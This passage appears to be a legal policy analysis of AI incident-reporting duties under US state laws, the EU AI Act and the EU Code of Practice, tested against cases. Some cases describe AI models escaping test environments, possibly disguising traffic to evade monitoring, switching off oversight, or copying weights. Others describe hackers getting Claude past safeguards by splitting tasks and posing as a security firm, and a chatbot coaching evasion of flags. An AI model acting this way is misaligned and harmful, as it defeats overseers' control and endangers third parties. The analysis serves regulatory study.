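| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Probably reportable | Not reportable |
| A research model gets out of its test environment without deceiving anyone, and nobody is hurt | Probably reportable | Not reportable |
| A model out of its developer's control injures one person | Probably reportable, if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable |
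| A model secretly switches off its developer's monitoring during ordinary work | Probably reportable | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model's bad medical advice seriously injures 200 people | Doubtful, since there may be no crime | Not reportable |

Supporters of the 2025 wording thought that regulators should hear about warning signs. In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi summed up a safety incident as something going wrong with a developer's safety measures that makes the developer more worried about the risk. Thezvi considered the reporting burden tiny, because a report needed only the date, the reason the event qualified and a short description, which could all fit in two sentences. Thezvi also dismissed the complaint that writing this notice within three days would distract a company from dealing with the incident.

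Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The bill's list of events partly supports this objection. People use frontier models without authorisation all the time, for example by sharing passwords, and AI agents often take steps that a user did not specifically request. The bill counted such events only if they gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, and it did not specify how large the increase had to be. A two-sentence report is easy to write, but it is hard to decide which of thousands of small events require one, especially with a maximum fine of $10 million for a first mistake and $30 million for later ones.

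Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that matching California may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. A company can analyse an incident once and apply the answer in each state, though the deadlines differ.

The amendment also broadened the law in two respects. It lowered the casualty figure from at least 100 people to more than 50 and extended the duty to all frontier developers. Some of the wording is still vague, since "materially increased catastrophic risk" is about as hard to apply as "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". For near misses the 2025 wording was clearly better. Lawmakers could have met most of Hochul's objection by deleting unauthorised use and confining autonomous behaviour to serious cases, while leaving the theft of weights reportable whether or not anyone was hurt.

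New York may still be able to recover some of what it gave up, such as notice of weight theft, without a new law. According to Morrison Foerster, the office that will run the scheme has broad power to make rules and can impose additional reporting requirements. California has no equivalent. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not to those of a critical safety incident or catastrophic risk.

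The penalties in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but these laws provide no civil penalty if it ignores that duty.

### Two incidents from 2026

In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. California's law, the only one of the three in force, also applies to unreleased models, because it defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

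Three of the four categories are easy to rule out if, as it appears, nobody was hurt. The model's internet access might count as a loss of control, but that matters only if there was a death or bodily injury. Even if the model had copied its own weights to an outside server, OpenAI would have had no duty to report it as weight theft.

That leaves deception, which depends on how the model got its access. If it only used a connection that engineers had left open, it deceived nobody. If it disguised its traffic to get past OpenAI's monitoring, the conditions on deception and subverting controls would probably be met. OpenAI would then have to decide whether the behaviour showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The company's eleven-day pause suggests that it took the event very seriously, but a precaution like this does not prove that the risk had increased.

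The case for reporting the same event would have been much stronger under New York's 2025 wording. The event looks like autonomous behaviour that no user requested and a failure of technical controls, and the company's reaction would have been some evidence of increased risk.

California may have learned of the event anyway, through OpenAI's regular summaries of risk from internal use or a voluntary report, but the public would see neither.

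The other incident involved Anthropic. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. In eSecurity Planet's October report, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

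None of the four categories fits. The intruders did not reach the weights, and even if they had, the theft would not have counted because no one was injured. No Anthropic model escaped control or deceived the company. The catastrophic-harm category includes cyberattacks by unsupervised models, but the damage was far below $1 billion and the researchers may well have been supervising their agents. That category also concerns the model doing the attacking, so if the attack had been large enough, whichever developer built the model behind Cathedral's agents would have had to report it, not Anthropic as the victim.

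The 2025 wording would have helped less here. Anthropic's administrative controls had failed, but it is debatable whether that was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of 100 deaths. One could argue that a company whose business systems are compromised in 12 hours may also be at risk of losing its model weights, or that salary records have nothing to do with weapons or crimes by AI. Lawyers might not have settled this within the 72 hours allowed for the report, which is roughly the problem Hochul had identified.

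Privacy law might still give some protection to people whose data the intruders exposed. If any of the customers' contact details belonged to people in the EU, Anthropic would have had to consider whether to notify a data-protection authority under the GDPR.

### Federal bills and the White House Accord

No federal law yet defines a reportable incident for frontier models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, three major proposals were before Congress or in draft on 4 December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

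The government could use these powers before anything had gone wrong, so they do not depend on a definition of an incident. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator working at OpenAI in September could have learned of the research model's internet access without anyone deciding whether it was a critical safety incident. The same draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a financial reason to care about harms not on the state lists.

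The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments, so it creates no legal duty to report incidents. The deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December are for other measures. Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

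Federal rules could nonetheless replace the state reporting duties. All three laws let a developer comply instead with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has formally designated. The federal document must contain standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. New York would still require copies of the federal reports. Illinois also requires the federal scheme to include independent audits, as Morrison Foerster points out. The Accord's promise of outside auditors might help meet that condition, but it would not be enough without an equivalent reporting standard.

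The federal government could also try to override the state laws without enacting an equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets of an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The White House has separately called for federal law to override state rules on AI development. But none of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

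If Congress writes its own list of reportable incidents, the method for changing it may matter as much as the first version. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that any federal law should let an agency adjust which incidents companies must report. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a bad definition fairly quickly. Amending a federal statute can take years, even when most people agree on the change.

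## Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires reports of much smaller harms than the American state laws do, but only for some kinds of AI. The event that companies have to report is a "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), this is any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
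- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to make an AI incident serious under the EU AI Act. The Act sets no billion-dollar damage threshold and does not require the AI to have done something that would be a crime if a human did it.

The EU AI Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education, border control and credit scoring. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model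 is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws.

A harm can be reportable under one article of the Act but not another. If a general chatbot seriously injures 200 people with bad medical advice, Article 73 normally does not apply, because general chatbots are not on the high-risk list. The model's developer may still have to report the injuries under Article 55 if the model is powerful enough.

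### The Commission's unfinished guidance

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission did not publish a draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, until 26 September, and it took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

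The draft is incomplete. Several lists of examples end in a bracketed ellipsis, and a sentence about when providers should contact certification bodies breaks off after a colon. Spain's AI supervisor has already written its own guide to reporting serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*.

The Commission's draft first defines "incident or malfunctioning". A system malfunctions if it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance its provider states in the technical documentation. An incident is an unplanned deviation in performance. The draft's examples are misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

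Under these definitions, harm caused by a system that works as its maker planned might not count as an incident. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, describe pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination, though each may have been working as intended. They urge the Commission to recognise that interactions between systems can cause unexpected behaviour.

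### Death and injury

The Commission based its account of serious harm to health on EU guidance about medical devices. Life-threatening illness counts, as does any condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer. So does a temporary impairment of a body function, which probably includes a broken wrist. A psychological disease is serious if it stops a person from carrying out significant activities of daily life.

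This would cover a chatbot user who develops severe depression, but probably not one who is distressed for a week and keeps going to work. The draft therefore avoids some of the problems that Gomez and colleagues found in grading psychological harm, but it does so by leaving out milder cases.

### Critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is whatever an essential service, such as electricity or water, needs to operate. Disrupting it counts as a serious incident only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. The Commission interprets "serious" broadly, and its examples include "disruption in social and economic activities."

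The irreversibility requirement is much harder to meet. The Commission's examples include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, the loss of patient records or civil registries that nobody can reliably restore, and a disabled power substation that takes years to replace.

Suppose an AI system that balances a city's electricity grid fails in January and leaves two million people without power for three days before engineers fully restore it. The disruption is serious but reversible, so it does not fit the Act's category of serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. The provider would still have to report it if someone died of cold. Under China's rules, a cybersecurity incident that left two million people without power would count as "major", however quickly power returned.

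If the provider can't yet tell whether the damage is permanent, the Commission expects an initial report.

### Property and the environment

The Commission treats damage to property as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The damage should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price, but the amount of money is not decisive. Other factors include cultural value, effects on people's livelihoods and whether the damage is repairable.

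Measuring damage as a percentage of the purchase price gives odd results. If an AI safety control on a gas boiler fails and starts a fire, €15,000 of damage to the kitchen of a house that cost €400,000 is 3.75 per cent, which is below the minimum. If the fire instead destroys a garden shed that cost €600, the loss is 100 per cent and the shed is unusable. A footnote in the draft adds that seriousness should generally reflect the scale of the harm and its monetary value, so the boiler's maker could argue that the shed doesn't count either.

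These criteria suit objects better than money. The $25.6 million scam left nothing broken or unusable, and the draft does not explain how to treat stolen funds. The AI system that deleted a company's code fits the criteria better, because the company could no longer use the code and may not have had a backup. But neither a voice generator nor a coding assistant is normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 would probably not apply to either case.

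The Commission draws on existing EU directives to assess environmental harm. Providers should consider the condition of the area before the incident, how far the damage extends, how long it will last and whether it is reversible. If an AI system caused a treatment plant to release sewage into a protected wetland for a month, the harm would probably count as serious, but a spill that a river dispersed overnight might not.

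### Sectors with their own reporting rules

Many high-risk systems are used in industries that already have to report accidents. To avoid duplicate reports, the Act often limits Article 73 reporting for these systems to infringements of fundamental rights. The table draws on the Act, the Commission's draft and the 2026 Omnibus.

| System | Other reporting rules | What Article 73 still requires |
|---|---|---|
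| Medical devices | Medical-device regulations | Rights infringements only |
| Systems that help run power, water, heating or road traffic | NIS2 and the EU directive on critical entities | Rights infringements only, on the Commission's reading |
| Credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance by financial companies | DORA | Rights infringements only |
| Lifts and toys | Product-safety laws | All four harms, possibly as well as a report under the product law |
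| Machinery | Machinery Regulation | Nothing directly, since the Omnibus |
| Cars, aircraft and marine equipment | Laws for each sector | Nothing |

In one of the Commission's own examples, an AI system misreads a medical scan, so a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis and the patient is harmed. Such software is normally a medical device, so its maker would report the injury under medical-device law rather than the AI Act.

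The Commission's reading of the exemption in Article 73(9) would also remove nearly all infrastructure incidents from reporting. The exemption depends on whether the provider is subject to equivalent reporting rules, but the Commission applies it to whole sectors. Suppose a software firm too small for NIS2 sells a grid-balancing system to an electricity company, and the system causes an irreversible blackout. Under the wording of the Act, the firm has to report the blackout because no equivalent rule binds it. Under the Commission's reading, it would report only rights infringements. That reading is hard to reconcile with another part of the same draft, where the Commission asks providers to treat some disruptions reported under NIS2 as serious incidents under the AI Act. The wording of the Act seems the better guide.

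Some of these rules are also only loosely equivalent. NIS2 covers events that compromise data or network services, and DORA's thresholds mostly measure disruption. If a bank's credit model runs smoothly but wrongly rejects thousands of borrowers at random, the errors may not meet DORA's thresholds. If they don't discriminate against anyone, they probably don't fall under the rights category either.

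### Infringements of fundamental rights

The rights category therefore applies most widely. It is also the only category without the word "serious". Read literally, it could make any breach of an EU law that protects fundamental rights reportable if an AI system led to the breach, even if it affected only one person, and only slightly.

The Commission reads it much more narrowly. Providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". (The Charter is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.) The Commission gives three examples:

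- a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender;
- a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or from certain neighbourhoods;
- a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

It adds examples for sectors with their own rules, such as a system that saves electricity by cutting off low-income areas, or an insurance tool that works out customers' genetic risks from their pharmacy purchases and raises their premiums.

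The Commission's legal argument for reading "large scale" into the rights category is weak. The Commission reasons that Article 73 applies only to serious incidents, so the category must be narrow. But the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of the four harms, so an infringement is serious by definition. The practical argument is stronger, because without some filter, authorities would receive reports that call for no action, but a court could still prefer the literal wording.

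### A hiring system that rejects women

Suppose a software company sells a system that screens job applications, and a supermarket chain uses it for 12,000 applicants. Half are women, and they are about as well qualified as the men. The system learned from past hiring decisions, which favoured men. It passes 1,800 men (30 per cent) and 900 women (15 per cent) on to recruiters. If it had passed women at the same rate as men, another 900 women would have reached recruiters.

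Nobody is injured, no infrastructure fails and no property is damaged. The company would have nothing to report under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, and the GDPR's breach rules would not apply because no data leaked.

Under Article 73, the software company is the provider and hiring is on the high-risk list. Passing equally qualified women at half the rate of men is a misclassification, so it counts as an incident or malfunction if the company did not plan it. EU law forbids sex discrimination in access to jobs, so the rejections probably infringe an obligation that protects a fundamental right. The company would struggle to argue that the scale was small, because 900 women were affected and the Commission uses almost the same case as an example. The company would have to report to the authority in the country where the discrimination took place, and that authority would have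 to inform the public bodies that enforce equality law.

The company would probably want to retrain the system at once, but under Article 73(6) it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

Small changes to the facts could change the answer. Suppose a family firm uses the same system for 14 applicants, and it rejects one woman because of her sex. That is still an infringement under the Act's wording, but the Commission would not expect a report because it is not on a large scale. If the supermarket had deliberately set the system to prefer men, the discrimination would be worse but might not count as an incident, because the system would have performed as planned. Equality law would still apply.

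### Is the rights category too vague?

DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague. The rights category is the easiest to criticise because an infringement is a legal conclusion, whereas a company can check whether someone went to hospital. Even the gap between 30 and 15 per cent doesn't prove an infringement, because EU law allows some neutral hiring criteria that disadvantage one sex if the employer can justify them. A court might take years to decide whether the criteria are justified, but the software company has only days to decide whether to report.

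The Commission's narrower reading replaces one vague test with two, because neither "significantly" nor "large scale" has a numerical threshold. If the system had wrongly rejected 40 women instead of 900, two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions about whether to report it, and a regulator would find it hard to penalise either.

One reply is that some cases clearly belong in the category, even if others are hard to classify. The European Commission's first example is the recruitment system, so a provider whose system excludes people by ethnicity can't plausibly claim not to know that the Commission had such cases in mind.

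Discrimination is also easier to measure than most rights infringements, because a company can compare pass rates. American agencies have long used a "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. In the supermarket example the figure is 50 per cent. The Commission could include a similar threshold in its final guidance. Falling below it would trigger reporting but would not decide whether the employer had broken the law.

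The Omnibus makes bias checks easier by letting providers and employers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions. Employers do not have to run these checks, though, so they can still avoid learning of any bias.

The reply works well for discrimination but less well for privacy, free expression or dignity, where there is no pass rate to compare. The Commission's filter also excludes some grave cases. If a false facial-recognition match leads police to hold an innocent man for two days, the infringement is severe but not large in scale. Impact materiality is a better test here, because a harm can qualify on gravity alone, even when it affects few people. The Commission could adopt "grave or large-scale" in the final version and still exclude trivial complaints.

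### What the Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its start date did not change. But Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so Article 73 has no systems to apply to until December 2027.

Deployers' duty to tell providers about serious incidents is in Section 3, so its start date has moved as well. The supermarket in the example doesn't yet have to tell the software company anything under the Act.

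According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether technical standards were ready. Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

Older systems may never come under Article 73. The exemption for systems already on the market applies to a whole type and model once the provider has lawfully sold a single unit. A company that sells its hiring software to one customer on 1 December 2027 could keep selling the same design to hundreds of other private firms without having to report a serious incident. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly. Companies often retrain hiring models, and the Act does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change.

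The European Union also changed which systems are high-risk. AI that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery moved to its own regulation, and the Commission must add rules reflecting Article 73 to that regulation by August 2028. The 2025 draft guidance is now out of date because it still lists machinery among the products covered by Article 73.

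The AI Office will receive reports from companies that build high-risk systems on their own models, and reports on high-risk systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Companies that use their own models still report to national authorities about systems for critical infrastructure, regulated products and the courts. Police, border authorities and banks that provide high-risk systems also report to national authorities.

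This change affects which country is told about an incident. Under Article 73, a provider reports to the country where the incident occurred, whereas the AI Office has to pass the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an AI developer based in Ireland sold the hiring system and the rejected women lived in Poland, the Omnibus would require the AI Office to inform the Irish authority. The duty to alert equality bodies still applies, with adaptations. The AI Office would presumably contact the Polish body, but the text doesn't specify this.

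The Omnibus also banned certain AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has been in force since 2 December 2026, but the Omnibus did not add a duty to report breaches. Image generators are not normally on the high-risk list, so a provider that found thousands of such images would not have to report them under Article 73. If the generator used a model with systemic risk, the model's developer might have to report under Article 55, because the ban is plainly meant to protect fundamental rights.

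### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office. But Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and a model is just one component of a system. Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. This suggests that accidents during training and testing can count, but the preamble only helps to interpret the law.

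The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, is for developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

Commitment 9 of the chapter covers incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the reportable events are:

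- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights;
- a death;
- serious harm to mental or physical health, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The cybersecurity item is the main addition to the Act's definition. Exfiltration means that someone without authorisation, or the model itself, gains access to the weights or moves them out of secure storage. A developer that has signed the Code has to report a serious theft of weights even if nobody is hurt, whereas California, New York and Illinois would require a report only after a death or injury. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server could also be reportable under the Code.

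The Code is narrower in one respect. The state laws cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if no harm follows, but act legal's list has no equivalent. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control, but it is not a reportable event in itself.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, signatories must also monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and give users, other developers and third parties a way to report problems. If the criminals behind the $25.6 million scam had used a signatory's model, these duties would make the signatory more likely to hear about it, although the stolen money still does not clearly fall under any of the four harms.

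Serious incident reports for general-purpose AI models cover the chain of events, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action, which is much more than the "short and plain statement" that Illinois requires. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

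### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the AI Office.

Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report.

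It is unclear whether the break-in caused any of the four harms in Article 3(49). If it injured nobody, it would have to fall under one of the other three categories. The infrastructure category would apply only if Hugging Face's servers were critical infrastructure and the damage was irreversible. Whether the property category applied would depend on how badly the models damaged the servers or the data on them. Whether the break-in breached fundamental rights would depend on whose data the models reached and how many people were affected.

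The Code is much clearer, because a cyberattack by a developer's own models closely fits its cybersecurity item. The case for a duty to report therefore depends largely on the Code. A developer that had not signed it could argue that a voluntary document can't add a fifth harm to the Act's definition, and that an accident inside a test is not a serious incident involving a model on the EU market. The preamble's reference to "development" weakens the second argument, but no court has ruled on either.

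## When a person stands between the AI system and the harm

Much of the harm that AI does to third parties depends on someone's choice, unlike the damage at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models caused with no outsider in between. A criminal follows a model's advice, a doctor trusts its reading of a scan, or a distressed user acts on what a chatbot told him. Whether such harm has to be reported depends largely on the causal test in the reporting threshold.

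### The causal tests

Two of California's four categories have the strictest wording. The theft of a model's weights counts if it "results in" death or bodily injury, and a loss of control counts if it is "causing" either. The California Legislature defined neither term.

The US Supreme Court read similar words narrowly in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). A man had died after a binge on several drugs, and the law gave the dealer who sold him heroin a longer sentence if the death resulted from it. Experts could not say that the man would have lived without the heroin, and the Court held that showing it had contributed to his death was not enough. California's courts do not have to follow a criminal case when they interpret a reporting law, but a developer could cite it.

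The definition of catastrophic risk uses a looser test, "materially contribute". This term is also undefined, but several causes can each contribute materially to one event, so the developer can't fall outside the test just by blaming the criminal.

The EU AI Act is looser still, since an incident counts if it "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm. In the Commission's example of the misread scan, the incident counts despite the doctor's own mistake.

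Only an early draft of New York's RAISE Act explicitly addressed cases where a person stands between the AI system and the harm. The New York State Senate's wording counted harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. The test was how much the model helped, even if the person could have caused the harm alone.

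California's exclusion for public information makes a different comparison, between what the model told the person and what he could have found elsewhere.

### One attack under each test

Suppose a man with some training in chemistry gets expert-level help from a chatbot, releases poison gas in an office block and seriously injures 120 people. That is enough casualties to meet the threshold in every rule above. Suppose also that someone could know that his chance of success was 30 per cent working alone and 50 per cent with the chatbot.

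If 100 such men had the chatbot's help, 50 would succeed, and 30 of those would have succeeded without it, assuming the help never makes anyone fail. The chatbot was therefore necessary in 20 of the 50 successes, or 40 per cent, so it is more likely than not that this man didn't need it.

| Test | Does the link hold? |
|---|---|
| "Results in" or "causing", read as in *Burrage* | No, because he would probably have succeeded anyway |
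| "Substantially easier or more likely" | Yes, because his chance of success rose by two-thirds |
| "Materially contribute" | Probably |
| "Materially contribute", where a textbook contains the same information | Probably not in California |
| "Directly or indirectly leads to" | Yes |

The textbook row is the most debatable. If the chatbot only repeated a published passage, the exclusion clearly applies. If it worked out why his attempt had failed, the underlying facts may all be public, but no book contains that answer. The developer would argue that the facts were public, and a regulator would argue that the answer was not public in that "form".

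The EU's test has the opposite weakness. If the man had used an AI translation tool to read one foreign article, that tool would arguably have led indirectly to the injuries, but nobody would learn anything from a report about it.

A developer won't have the figures of 30 and 50 per cent. Its logs will record what the man asked and what the model answered, so the developer can judge whether the help was substantial much more easily than whether he would have failed without it. This is a good reason to prefer the draft New York test to one that requires the help to have been necessary. The American rule on medical devices sets an even lower threshold, requiring a maker to report when its device "may have" contributed to an injury.

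Gomez and colleagues encountered this problem with an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Indian authorities had disrupted. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. The framework excluded the case, but it does let assessors state how confident they are in their answer about causation, which suits such cases better than a plain yes or no.

### The espionage campaign

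Hackers turned Claude Code against about 30 organisations in September 2025, using custom software to coordinate its work. Their targets included critical national infrastructure in several countries, according to Gomez and colleagues. In its account that November, Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The hackers had broken the attack into harmless-looking tasks and told the model it was working for a security firm.

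No American AI law required a report, because none of the state laws was yet in force. Whether EU law required one depended partly on which Claude model the hackers used, because Article 55 of the AI Act already applied to new models but not to older ones. The harm also fits poorly into the Act's list of serious incidents, because spies copy data and usually try not to disrupt anything. The cybersecurity item in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, fits better if it covers break-ins at other companies.

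The same campaign would almost certainly not be reportable in California today. The damage would have to exceed $1 billion, and it is unclear whether a copied file counts as lost property. The attack would also have to involve "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". People chose the targets and approved the important steps, so Anthropic could fairly argue that this was meaningful supervision.

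Under California's definition, human involvement does not rule out a report when a model helps someone make a chemical weapon, but it does when a model helps someone attack computers. A possible defense of this difference is that ordinary criminal law already deals with hackers, whereas an AI that attacks by itself is new. But four to six human decisions are a weak reason to treat a campaign that a machine otherwise ran as ordinary crime.

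The organisations that the hackers entered may have had their own reporting duties under privacy or cybersecurity law. But they would have reported a break-in, and probably could not have seen from their own systems that the hackers had used Claude. Only Anthropic could connect the attacks. It chose to close the accounts, warn the affected organisations, contact the authorities and publish its findings. Under the framework that Gomez and colleagues tested, the campaign would have been escalated at once.

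### A death after long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended the conversations. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) recounts that the parents called ChatGPT a "suicide coach" and that Congress held hearings on such cases.

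OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court that November. It argued that his misuse of the product had caused the harm, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years beforehand, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

Both sides could be right about many of these facts and still disagree about the cause. Gomez and colleagues found that nobody can say, for a single exchange, whether psychological harm would have happened without the AI. A test that required the AI to be necessary for the harm would therefore exclude nearly every such death, however the chatbot had behaved.

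No AI-incident duty applied when he died. California's present law would not require a report either. One death is far below the figure for catastrophic harm, and his parents' complaint describes a chatbot that answered dangerously, which is hard to call a loss of control. (California also has a law on companion chatbots, SB 243. As passed in 2025, it requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, starting in July 2027. That produces a yearly count and no report on any one death.)

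If a similar death happened in the EU today, the developer would probably have to report it under Article 55, provided the article already covers the model. One death is enough, even if its link to the model is indirect. If the developer were OpenAI, it would have difficulty arguing that nothing had malfunctioned, because it acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That loss of reliability is close to what the Commission's draft guidance calls an unplanned deviation in performance.

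The report would not have to concede that the chatbot caused the death, and a well-drafted form would make that explicit.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, according to DW. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that the attack injured another 27 people.

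Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence, and about a dozen employees reviewed them, according to Van Dort. Some discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting them sooner.

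The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy disclosed that the company had discovered her second account after the police named her as the killer (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return had missed her.

Gomez and colleagues discarded the case at their first step, reasoning that AI could have helped detect the attacker but was "not in the causal chain". A September report in the magazine Mother Jones casts doubt on this. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine reported that ChatGPT, on the attacker's second account, described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction so that nobody would flag her again. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the article.

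If the magazine is right, the chatbot may have contributed to the attack as well as offering a chance to stop it. An indirect link would then be easy to argue, but a material contribution would be harder to argue because information about shotguns is widely available. Coaching someone to avoid detection, however, is a different kind of help.

An incident report would not have been mandatory under either reading. Canada had no law requiring one. California's law was in force, but the attack killed or injured 35 people, fewer than the "more than 50" in the definition, and involved none of the listed kinds of conduct. The EU Act might have applied to the same events in Europe if the chatbot's answers had led to the deaths.

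### Reporting an incident and warning the police

Most of the public anger was about OpenAI not warning anyone in June 2025. An incident-reporting duty would not have required a warning, because no incident had happened yet.

An incident report describes an event and an AI system to a regulator, so that the regulator and the developer can fix the cause. It need not name the user. A warning to the police is about a person and what that person might do, so it is useless without a name. An unnecessary incident report wastes a few hours of an official's time, but an unnecessary warning may send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. A low threshold is therefore much easier to justify for incident reports than for warnings.

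Some laws come close to a duty to warn, but none clearly covered this case. The state laws require notice to the police within 24 hours, but only once there is a critical safety incident. In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life. That threshold is low, but it is unsettled whether Article 18 covers private chatbot conversations.

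American courts have imposed a duty to protect on therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A chatbot company is not a therapist, and American law generally does not require one person to warn about another unless the two have a special relationship.

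Bruno (2026) reports in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026, alleging that the company should have alerted the police. Survivors and families have also sued. Bruno cautions that one report might not have prevented the attack.

### OpenAI's threshold then and now

In 2025, OpenAI referred users to the police only when a case involved an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Reviewers found no credible or imminent planning in the June conversations.

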